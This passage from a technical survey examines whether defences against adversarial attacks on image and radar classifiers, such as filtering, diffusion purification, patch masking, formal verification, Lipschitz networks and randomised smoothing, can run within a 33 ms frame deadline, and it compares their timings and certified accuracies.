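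Compressing AlexNet from 228 to 18 MB barely changed its robust accuracy on ship images, which went from 39.04% to 38.99%. But the classifier was poor from the start, with a clean accuracy of only about 45% on five classes after training on 500 images.

ARMOR measures robust accuracy only against 20-step PGD, with one budget and one per-pixel limit. AutoAttack would probably produce lower accuracies. Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not explain how the attack obtained gradients from the 8-bit networks, so gradient masking could have inflated those networks' scores. Small differences between versions may not mean much either. One pruned Attn-CNN reached 77.61%, above the original's 75.71%, which suggests that extra training can change the result by about as much as compression does.

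### Attacks that the training did not include

A network trained against PGD can resist other attacks that obey the same limit. Chen and colleagues tested their robust MSTAR networks with several attacks not used in training. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, accuracy generally stayed between 70 and 90%.

However, the networks had almost no resistance to PGD at a slightly larger attack budget of 3/255, a change of only three brightness levels. The small training budget was probably the cause, since the networks that Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained at 8/255 kept 75 to 84% accuracy against attacks of that size. But the two groups prepared their images differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

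Chen and colleagues also found weaknesses when they measured perturbations differently, limiting the square root of the summed squared pixel changes to 0.3. Under this limit, an attacker can shift one pixel by 77 brightness levels or a hundred pixels by nearly 8 each. The robust ResNets withstood the single-step attack but lost much of their accuracy under PGD. A-ConvNet and the VGG networks had gained less from the training.

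Printed patches differ even more from small pixel changes, and they usually target the detector. Adversarial training is harder to generalise for detectors because the attacker may want to hide an object, move its box or change its label. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that such training usually depends on a single aim, perturbation budget and loss function, which may limit its value against new attacks.

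*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested repeated rounds of attack and defence on the fast detector YOLOv10. In each round, the researchers optimised a patch against the current detector, then trained the detector to resist it. Later patches worked better than earlier ones against detectors they were not designed for, and the study concluded that adversarial training alone did not harden YOLOv10 sufficiently.

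*ARMOR: Manifold-Oriented Training for Adversarially Robust Aerial Object Detection under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a separate method also called ARMOR, which trains the older YOLOv3 detector to find cars in aerial video. In the published examples, the attacker knew the defence and placed patches on the cars. The trained detector still found the cars with an average confidence of 0.62, while the other defences shown scored below the detection threshold of 0.50. But the 780 training images and 63 test images came from the same video of one side street. Testing the detector on another street would show whether it had learned to resist patches in general or mainly to recognise cars in that scene.

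## Which defences that process every input can meet the deadline?

Few defences that process every input fit within a 33 ms frame. The fastest, such as filtering the image, take almost no time but give little protection against an attacker who knows about them and can allow for them. Rebuilding the image with a generative model takes from a tenth of a second to more than half a minute. The best results so far are for printed patches, where some defences add only 2 or 3 ms on a workstation GPU and come with a proof of robustness, but they lower clean accuracy by several percentage points.

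### Counting forward passes

A defence that runs $k$ forward passes in sequence, each lasting $t$ ms, takes about $kt$ ms. The earlier 33 ms budget allows at most 3 passes, including the one the system makes anyway.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) timed a range of patch defences on an RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, and most of the results agree with this rule. The undefended network, a transformer called ViT-B, took 7.5 ms per image. PatchCleanser, which classifies many masked copies of each image, performed about 68 times as many operations, so the rule predicts roughly 510 ms, and it took 461 ms. But another defence, ECViT, took 1,594 ms, four times as long as its operation count suggests. Counting passes is therefore enough to reject a defence that is far too slow, but one near the limit has to be timed.

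Batching the copies helps up to a point. On the same GPU, ViT-B processed 113 images a second one at a time and 191 in batches of four, so four copies took 21 ms instead of 35 ms. Batches of 32 reached only 200 images a second, because four copies already kept the GPU busy and each further copy added about 5 ms. Batching would probably help more with a small network on a large GPU and less with a large network on an embedded chip.

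Parallel hardware reduces the delay but not the total computation. If one pass draws 10 watts for 4 ms, running one pass per frame at 30 frames a second averages 1.2 watts. Ten passes per frame average about 12 watts whether they run in turn or together, but hardware that finishes them all in 4 ms has to draw 100 watts during that time. A mast with mains power might supply this, but a small drone could not.

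### Compressing and smoothing the image

JPEG compression, blurring and added noise need no extra forward pass, and many cameras compress their images anyway. These steps are meant to destroy a finely tuned perturbation while leaving the object recognisable.

This can work against one attacker and fail against another. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the linear truck classifier have weights of 0.03 and −0.01. An attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, each by $\varepsilon$, which lowers the truck score by $0.04\varepsilon$. If the system first replaces both pixels with their average, the two changes cancel and the attack has no effect. But the blur and the classifier together form another linear classifier, with a weight of 0.01 on each pixel. An attacker who knows about the blur darkens both pixels by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the score by $0.02\varepsilon$. In a test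 with the old attack, the blur would appear to give complete protection, but it only halves the damage.

In a deep network, many transformations cause gradient masking, as 8-bit conversion can. JPEG compression does so by rounding numbers, and random resizing does so by changing the gradient from one run to the next. Testers have standard ways around both. For JPEG, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which compresses the image as usual but computes the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. For random transformations, they use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws.

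Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used methods like these in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to retest nine defences from a single conference. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

Simple filters have done no better since. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) details the test reported in the latency survey, in which an adaptive attacker defeated twelve filters on a device that sends uncertain images to a server. The filters were different settings of six transformations, including three levels of JPEG compression, three strengths of noise, a median filter and random resizing. The attacker used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 to try to make the device uncertain.

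An attack on the undefended system raised the share of 1,000 test images that the device sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. Strong JPEG compression, the best filter setting, lowered this only to 85.6% against an attacker who ignored the filters. An attacker who accounted for the filter removed nearly all of this gain. Without an attack, filtering lowered the device's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of images sent to the server by up to 7.5 points.

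The experiment measured confidence, not misclassification. It was also a severe test, because without a defence a budget of only 0.5/255 was enough to send nearly every image to the server. Some filters might do better against an attacker with a budget that small.

A newer filter-based defence, *DRIFT* (2025), reportedly takes 0.4 ms per image and withstands adaptive attacks. The timing used ResNet-50, which took 11.8 ms for a single image in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, so the 0.4 ms probably leaves out the classifier or averages over a large batch. If the filter adds only 0.4 ms, it easily fits in the slack. Another group needs to test whether it withstands adaptive attacks, because many earlier claims of this kind have failed.

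### Rebuilding the image with a generative model

Purification replaces the input with a cleaned version and classifies that instead. Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. DiffPure, a well-known example, first adds noise on purpose:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,z.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is random noise, and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the input remains. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, each requiring a pass through a large network. If the method works, the adversarial perturbation disappears along with the noise. The perturbation can survive if too little noise is added, but too much may cause the model to reconstruct the object as something else.

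The repeated steps make purification slow. According to *DRIFT*, DiffPure takes 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per photograph, depending on how much noise it adds. *NADD* (2026) reports 0.5 seconds for ten steps on the small CIFAR-10 images and 1.2 seconds on ImageNet. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, at about 50 ms each on CIFAR-10, so even one step would overrun a 33 ms frame.

Slower methods do not always protect better. *VideoPure* (2025) tested defences for video classifiers against attacks that included BPDA. A version of DiffPure took 37.8 seconds on an RTX 3090 GPU and had an average defence score of 70.6%, while VideoPure took 8.5 seconds and scored 82.3%.

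Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, also trained a model to clean a noisy image in one step. They mixed adversarial perturbations into the training noise so that the model would learn to remove both. At run time, the outlines of the input guide the model, which helps it preserve the object's shape. The method takes 0.1 seconds per image and has a robust accuracy of 74.19% on ImageNet. Another shortened method, *DBLP* (2025), takes 0.2 seconds.

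Both papers describe their methods as real-time, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the term for a step that takes "under one second". At 30 frames a second, 0.1 seconds is three frames and a second is thirty. One-step purification would use up most of the added delay that the driving networks described earlier could tolerate, and would process only ten images a second unless several copies ran in parallel. It might suit a system with a longer deadline.

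The 74.19% should also be read with caution, because the paper's problem statement describes an attack on the classifier alone, not on the purifier and classifier together. An adaptive attack on a many-step purifier takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to pass through every step, so a weak defence can look strong if nobody has attacked it thoroughly. A one-step purifier takes less computation both to test properly and to attack.

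There is little evidence for radar. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* (Arun, Soni and Raj, 2026) compares an ordinary network with two classifiers that incorporate generative models. The ordinary network took 4.2 ms per image, and the other two took 13.4 ms and 15.6 ms, with the slower time measured on a Jetson Xavier. Replacing the 4 ms classifier in the time budget with either of them would miss the 33 ms frame deadline. Under a PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, the slower design had 78.0% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary network.

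That 52.1% is surprisingly high, because the ordinary MSTAR networks in Chen and colleagues' study kept only 7 to 28% under PGD with an eighth of this budget. Arun and colleagues may have tuned their attack badly, in which case the advantage of the generative designs could be much smaller than it appears.

### Taking a vote

An ensemble classifies the input with several networks and combines their answers. Running three 4 ms networks one after another would leave 0.3 ms of slack in the earlier budget. The networks might also make the same mistake, since a perturbation that fools one often fools others. An attacker who knows all three can also attack their combined score. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, is usually slower still.

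Voting gives better protection against patches if each vote is based on only part of the image. One method classifies small crops and picks the class with the most votes, so a patch can affect only the crops that overlap it. If the crops are vertical strips 20 pixels wide, one starting at each of 224 columns, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips. The patch cannot change the result if the winning class leads by more than 102 votes (2 × 51).

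However, each of the 224 votes needs its own forward pass. According to Xiang and colleagues, an early defence of this kind was more than 200 times slower than the ordinary network. Two later defences, ViP and ECViT, use transformers and need fewer operations, but took between 174 ms and 1.6 seconds per image on the A4000.

### Masking patches

PatchCleanser applies a set of masks to the image, one at a time, and checks whether the prediction changes. The masks are chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. On an unaltered image, the predictions usually agree, because a good classifier can recognise a partly hidden object.

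If the predictions disagree, PatchCleanser takes each masked copy whose prediction differs from the majority and tries a second mask in each position. If the first mask covered the patch, the prediction should stay the same wherever the second mask goes, so the defence accepts a prediction that does not change.

The most robust version takes 461 ms per image and a faster one takes 83 ms. An attacker may be able to slow the defence further, because the second round runs only when the first predictions disagree. With 36 masks, each masked copy whose prediction differs from the majority could need up to 36 more passes. Timing tests should therefore include images with patches, because unaltered images will often skip the second round.

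PatchCURE saves time by running the first part of the network only once. It then masks the intermediate features instead of the pixels, and repeats only the last part of the network for each mask. This works only if the patch has not already affected every feature, so Xiang and colleagues limited the region of the image that each feature depends on. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each region is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring regions start $s$ pixels apart, the patch affects at most

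$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. For example, with $p = r = 32$ and $s = 16$, it affects at most 4 in each direction, or 16 of the 196 features in a 14 by 14 grid.

The table gives results on ImageNet photographs. The certified accuracy is for one square patch that covers 2% of the image and may be anywhere in it.

| Classifier | Time on RTX A4000 (ms) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
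|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defence | 7.5 | 83.7 | 0 |
| PatchCURE, fast | 9.8 | 76.3 | 47.1 |
| PatchCURE, medium | 21.1 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| PatchCURE, slower | 32.4 | 81.8 | 47.5 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.7 | 82.0 | 55.1 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 460.6 | 82.5 | 61.1 |

The fast version adds only 2.3 ms to ViT-B. If it replaced the 4 ms classifier in the earlier budget, a frame with one object would take 30.8 ms and meet the deadline, but a second object would make the frame 7.3 ms late. The slower version takes three times as long. It recovers 5.5 points of clean accuracy but adds almost nothing to certified accuracy. The defences in this table with substantially better guarantees take at least 80 ms.

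The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but only for one patch of the assumed size. A target classifier usually receives a close crop of the vehicle, and a printed pattern across a car's roof could easily fill much more than 2% of that crop. Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows. The timings come from a workstation GPU, a set-up that Xiang and colleagues consider closer to a cloud server than to an embedded device.

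### Protecting the detector

Masking inside the classifier does not help if a patch stops the detector from finding the car, as the printed patterns in the outdoor tests were designed to do. A defence in front of the detector runs once per frame, however many objects are in view, but it has to process the whole frame. A high-definition frame has 41 times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 photographs in the patch tests, and the computation that diffusion purification needs depends heavily on resolution.

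Some detector results look promising, though the attackers did not adapt to the defences. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis, Chen and Petit tested an existing diffusion purifier against four latency attacks on the small YOLOv8n detector. The attacks made the detector produce between 152 and 300 boxes, and the purifier reduced this to the normal count of 5. JPEG compression worked nearly as well against three of the attacks but left 55 boxes under the fourth, and it was less consistent on the newer YOLOv12n.

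These tests counted boxes and did not measure the time saved. Even a one-step purifier that takes 100 ms would delay each frame by far more than the 26 ms the Groundswell attack added in the earlier experiment. JPEG compression is fast enough, but its success against attackers who ignored it is weak evidence that it would stop adaptive ones, as the twelve filter settings showed.

Much of the research on defences was not designed for systems with deadlines. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri classified 115 of the 237 works they reviewed as mainly about defences, and only 33 of those were specific to autonomous systems. They propose scoring defences on real-time capability, resource efficiency, adaptability to new threats and interpretability. Such scores could help engineers choose which defences to test, but whether a defence meets the deadline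 depends on its running time on their own hardware.

### Which ones fit?

The last column of this table applies the earlier 33 ms budget to a frame with one object. The device is in brackets where known.

| Defence | Time per image | Attack covered | Adaptive attacks | Fits the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve filter settings (Gu and colleagues) | No extra pass | Small pixel changes that lower confidence | Tried, and all succeeded | Probably |
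| *DRIFT* | 0.4 ms | Small pixel changes | Its developers report robustness | Yes, if 0.4 ms is the added time |
| *VideoPure* | 8.5 s per video (RTX 3090) | Small changes to video | Tried with BPDA | No |
| One-step purification (Lei and colleagues) | 100 ms | Small pixel changes | Outside its problem statement | No |
| Slower generative radar design (Arun and colleagues) | 15.6 ms (Jetson Xavier) | Small changes to radar images | Reported, but the attack may be weak | No, 3.3 ms late |
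| Voting over crops, ViP and ECViT | 174 ms to 1.6 s (RTX A4000) | One patch, 2% of the image | Covered by proof | No |
| PatchCleanser | 83 to 461 ms (RTX A4000) | One patch, 2% of the image | Covered by proof | No |
| PatchCURE, fast version | 9.8 ms (RTX A4000) | One patch, 2% of the image | Covered by proof | Yes |

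## What can be proved about a classifier, and can it be proved in time?

For a given image and perturbation budget, engineers can often prove that no permitted change alters the predicted class. With an ordinary network, a proof may take seconds or minutes per image, so they have to do this before deployment. Some networks can certify each new frame in a single forward pass, because their designers limited how much a change in the image can shift the scores. However, these networks are less accurate on unaltered images and provably withstand only very small changes.

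### Proofs for test images, certificates for new ones

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a budget, and tries to prove that every image within the budget gets the same class. It can also refute the claim by finding a counterexample, an image within the budget that gets a different class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier complete if it always finds a counterexample when one exists. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" instead.

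Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier is correct and stable on 700 of 1,000 test images, with a budget of 8/255. Each proof covers one test image and the images whose pixel values all differ from it by at most 8 levels out of 255. If the sun comes out and brightens the scene by ten levels, the proof does not apply to the camera's next frame, even if the frame shows the same truck from the same place.

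If the test images are a random sample of what the system will see, the 700 proofs support an estimate that the classifier should be provably correct on 70% of future images, give or take 3 percentage points. But the estimate does not identify which images those are, and it may fail when conditions change, as accuracy did for the radar classifiers that had learned to recognise the background.

If a network has few inputs, a proof made before deployment can cover every combination of values they can take. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes tests on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have five inputs, so a verifier can check whole ranges of flight conditions. An image has thousands of inputs, and nobody can write down pixel ranges that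 contain every picture of a truck and nothing else. Another test works around this by attaching an image generator to the network, so that five numbers determine the whole picture. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from the chosen ranges of those numbers, but real cameras also produce pictures that the generator cannot.

For each new frame, the system has to compute a certificate, which is a radius within which the predicted class provably stays the same. The certificate is useful even if an attacker altered the frame before the system received it, because distance is symmetric. If the received frame has a certified radius of 0.3 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original is inside the radius and the classifier would give it the same class.

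### Bounding the output of a two-neuron network

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.2. Two neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2),$$

and the network outputs "truck" if the score $s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.35$ is positive. For the unaltered image, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.45.

The simplest proof method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.6, so $h_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.35 = −0.35. This bound is negative, so it does not prove that the class stays "truck".

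The bound is too pessimistic because it combines two situations that cannot occur together. The first neuron's output falls to 0.6 only if $x_1 = 0.4$, while the second neuron's output rises to 0.6 only if $x_1 = 0.8$. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Linear bounds reduce the error by keeping a formula in terms of the pixels instead of just a range. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive here, $h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. The second neuron is harder, because $x_1 - x_2$ can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6, and the neuron outputs zero for part of that range. Over the whole range, though, its output never rises above a straight line:

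$$h_2 \le 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.15.$$

Substituting this into the score gives

$$s \ge 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.5,$$

which is lowest at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, where it equals −0.05. The bound is much closer to zero, but it still doesn't prove the claim.

Branch-and-bound search splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and the score is $2x_2 - 0.35$, which is at least 0.05. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.35$, which is at least 0.25. The score is positive in both cases, so no permitted change alters the class.

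Interval bounds take roughly as long as two forward passes, because the computer carries a lower and an upper value through each layer. A branch-and-bound search can take far longer, because 40 neurons that can each be zero or positive give about a trillion combinations, although a good verifier rules out most of them in large groups. According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Brau and colleagues consider even the faster, incomplete methods too slow for systems with soft deadlines.

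### What the best verifiers managed in 2025

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that measures how much verifiers can prove within a time limit. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. In 2025, the limits for one set of problems could total at most six hours. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it ran out of time. It earned no bonus for finishing sooner.

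Seven tools competed on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, used a machine with 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. PyRAT came third on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound search, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on this approach.

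The table shows results on six sets of image problems. A problem counts as solved if the tool proved the claim or found a counterexample.

| Images and network | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Solved by α,β-CROWN (%) | Solved by NeuralSAT (%) | Solved by PyRAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 100 | 29 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 43.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 137 | 38 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 51.5 |
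| CIFAR-10, small transformers | 125 | 0 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 17 | 1 | 100 | No result | 77.8 |
| Digits and CIFAR-10, fully connected | 22 | 131 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0 | 43 | 95.6 | No result | No result |

A high solved share can come from finding counterexamples rather than proving robustness. On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples. The shares also don't measure certified accuracy, because the people who set the problems chose which images to include. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems, and left out images that a basic version of its method could already verify. Without that selection, the share of proofs would probably have been higher.

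The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems had a time limit of 100 seconds per image. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 3,000 frames in that time. Even on ACAS Xu, where each network has only 300 neurons, α,β-CROWN typically took about 8 seconds per proof. About 6 of those seconds were start-up time, which a permanently running system would incur only once, but the camera would still deliver 60 frames in the other 2 seconds.

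Verifiers also make mistakes. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the most of any tool. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so if those counterexamples are valid, at least 19 of NNV's proofs are wrong. The main scoring gave NNV no penalty and ranked it first on these problems. A second scoring, which allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples, rejected 19 of its proofs. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

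Another set of 50 problems tested directly for such mistakes. The α,β-CROWN team built networks with hidden counterexamples, so every claim to be verified was false. The team's own tool found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT reported 12 of the false claims as proved and another tool, CORA, reported 18. An engineer who relies on a proof should therefore check it with a second verifier and a strong attack.

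These results may already be out of date. The VNN-COMP organisers planned to present the next results in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), but no published report of them appears to be available as of early October.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A certificate can be very cheap if the engineers know in advance how sensitive the network is. Let $F(x)$ be the list of class scores for image $x$. The network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

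$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of images. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares. If an attacker changes the image by a distance $r$, the list of scores moves by at most $Lr$.

The margin is the difference between the highest score and the next highest. It shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. If each moves by $a$, the margin shrinks by $2a$ and the list of scores moves by $\sqrt{2}\,a$, so the margin can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the movement of the list. The class therefore cannot change within the radius

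$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

If the scores are 0.8 for truck and 0.3 for bulldozer and $L = 1$, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. The normal forward pass already produces both scores, so computing the certificate takes only a subtraction and a division. This adds practically nothing to the classifier's 4 ms in the earlier time budget.

Finding a small enough $L$ is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid value, but usually a huge one. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and the radius in the example shrinks to about 0.0000003. The true sensitivity may be far lower, but the system can only use a proved value.

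Designers therefore build networks from layers that never increase distances. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its input, leaves distances unchanged, and common activation functions such as the one in the two-neuron example do not increase them. Adding a penalty to the training loss pushes the weight matrices towards being orthogonal, but Brau and colleagues point out that the result is only approximate, so the strict guarantee is lost. Other methods calculate the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or restrict each training step so that the matrix stays orthogonal.

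After training, engineers can usually store the final weights and run the network as fast as an ordinary one of the same design. But SOC layers repeat part of the calculation for every image, and several other types of layer each need a Fourier transform and its inverse. Standard transformer attention layers are unsuitable because no finite $L$ holds for them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

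A known $L$ does not guarantee a useful radius, because the radius also depends on the margin between the two highest scores. If those scores are almost equal, even a network with $L = 1$ has a correct certified radius of nearly zero. Designers therefore use a training loss that penalises small margins. This tends to reduce accuracy, because a network whose scores can change only slowly has trouble separating similar images from different classes.

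### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies mentioned earlier, can certify any network, including a transformer. Each copy has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel. If the network gives the winning class to at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is more than one half, the majority cannot change within an L2 radius of

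$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes this certificate to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.933) \approx 1.5$. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the winning share determines its distance from the image, and the majority changes when the image reaches it. For the same winning share, no other boundary shape can make the majority change at a shorter distance.

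The system cannot try every possible copy, so it estimates $p$ from $n$ random ones and uses a lower confidence bound. Even if all $n$ copies get the same class, the true share might be slightly below 100%. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ agreements in a row would have a probability of only 0.001:

$$p^n = 0.001, \qquad p = 0.001^{1/n}.$$

The table shows the best case for $\sigma = 0.25$, in which all copies agree. It converts the number of copies to time using both the earlier 4 ms classifier and a figure from a real test. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues reported about 110 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti GPU. If they used 100,000 copies, the usual number, each copy took about 1.1 ms.

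| Copies | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius | Time at 4 ms per copy | Time at 1.1 ms per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0007 | 40 ms | 11 ms |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 | 0.4 s | 0.11 s |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 4 s | 1.1 s |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 6.7 min | 1.8 min |

Smoothing needs at least ten copies to certify anything at this confidence level, and ten copies give a radius of about a fifth of one brightness level on a single pixel. The 33 ms budget allows only three forward passes on that hardware, so smoothing cannot certify anything in time unless it runs many copies in parallel. A hundred copies give a much larger radius, but at 1.1 ms each they take more than three frames. Going from 100 copies to 100,000 multiplies the computation by a thousand and the radius by only about 2.5.

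In practice some copies will disagree, and a single disagreement among 100 reduces the radius from 0.375 to about 0.34. The noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, so the network needs training to recognise objects through it. More noise can increase the radius but makes the object harder to recognise.

A smoothing certificate can also be wrong by chance. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may rest on an overestimate of $p$, which at 30 frames a second could mean one every 33 seconds. The system would then be relying on a larger radius than the image has, though the predicted class may still be correct.

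*RRISE* lists several ways to use fewer copies. Some stop as soon as the estimate is stable, and others use fewer copies for easy images and more for ambiguous ones. These methods lower the average time but may not help in the worst case. They could also allow a new latency attack, in which an attacker makes images ambiguous to force the system to classify more copies.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the sampling. The method treats the network as linear near the image and calculates how the noise affects the scores. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. A speedup of that size would cut the 400 seconds in the table to about 0.8 seconds, or 24 frames. Starting with fewer copies would reduce the time further. A deep network is not exactly linear even near one image,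 so engineers should check whether the guarantee accounts for the approximation error before relying on it.

### How much accuracy a certificate costs

The table compares the certified accuracies of recent networks. The CIFAR-10 results for SABR and BRONet-L come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). SABR trains a network so that interval-style bounds on it stay tight, while BRONet-L has a known Lipschitz constant. The other results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which removes convolutions and mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting features sideways, an operation that leaves distances unchanged.

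| Network | Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| SABR | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 52.0 | 35.3 |
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-10 | L2 radius 36/255 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | L2 radius 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with extra data | CIFAR-10 | L2 radius 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
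| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | L2 radius 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | L2 radius 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The L2 certificates cover far smaller changes than the per-value ones, although their certified accuracies are much higher. Changing every one of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ moves the image an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 36/255 covers a change of only 0.65 brightness levels in each. BRONet-L, for example, has 70.6% certified accuracy at that radius, but only 21.0% accuracy under an attack with the common budget of 8/255 per value.

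Radar images need an even larger radius. On a 128 by 128 image, changing every pixel by one brightness level is an L2 distance of 128/255. PGD changes no larger than that made the ordinary MSTAR networks misclassify most images. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255, but that radius is too small to cover such an attack. All the networks in the table classify photographs, so their accuracy on radar images could be quite different.

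SABR's accuracy at 8/255 is low but tightly bounded. An attack left 35.7% accuracy and the proofs guarantee at least 35.3%, so accuracy against the best possible attacker lies between those figures. The best adversarially trained network in the earlier comparison had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, but no proof rules out a stronger attack that would lower it.

An interval check takes about two forward passes, or 8 ms for the earlier classifier, so it would just fit in the 8.3 ms of slack with one object in view. But the published figures may come from a slower search, and if so, intervals alone would certify fewer images.

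LipNeXt needs only one forward pass, but that pass takes a lot of computation. The largest version has 2 billion parameters, about 47 times as many as the ResNet101 tested on MSTAR. In Hu and colleagues' tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide, which takes about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. A system with a 4 ms limit may have to use a smaller, less accurate version. It would also lose clean accuracy, since even the 2-billion-parameter network reached only 57% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary ViT-B in the patch tests.

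At a radius of 36/255 on ImageNet, certified accuracy without extra training data rose from 35.0% for an earlier network, LiResNet, to 37.6% for BRONet and 41.2% for LipNeXt. Larger training sets may raise it further.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that the class is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a striped truck "bus" by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that small changes to the image will leave that label in place. An attacker who can exceed the budget might push an image so far into the wrong class that its certified radius is larger than the original's. A large radius is therefore poor evidence that the label is right. When the radius is small, the answer could change, and the system needs a rule for whether to abstain.

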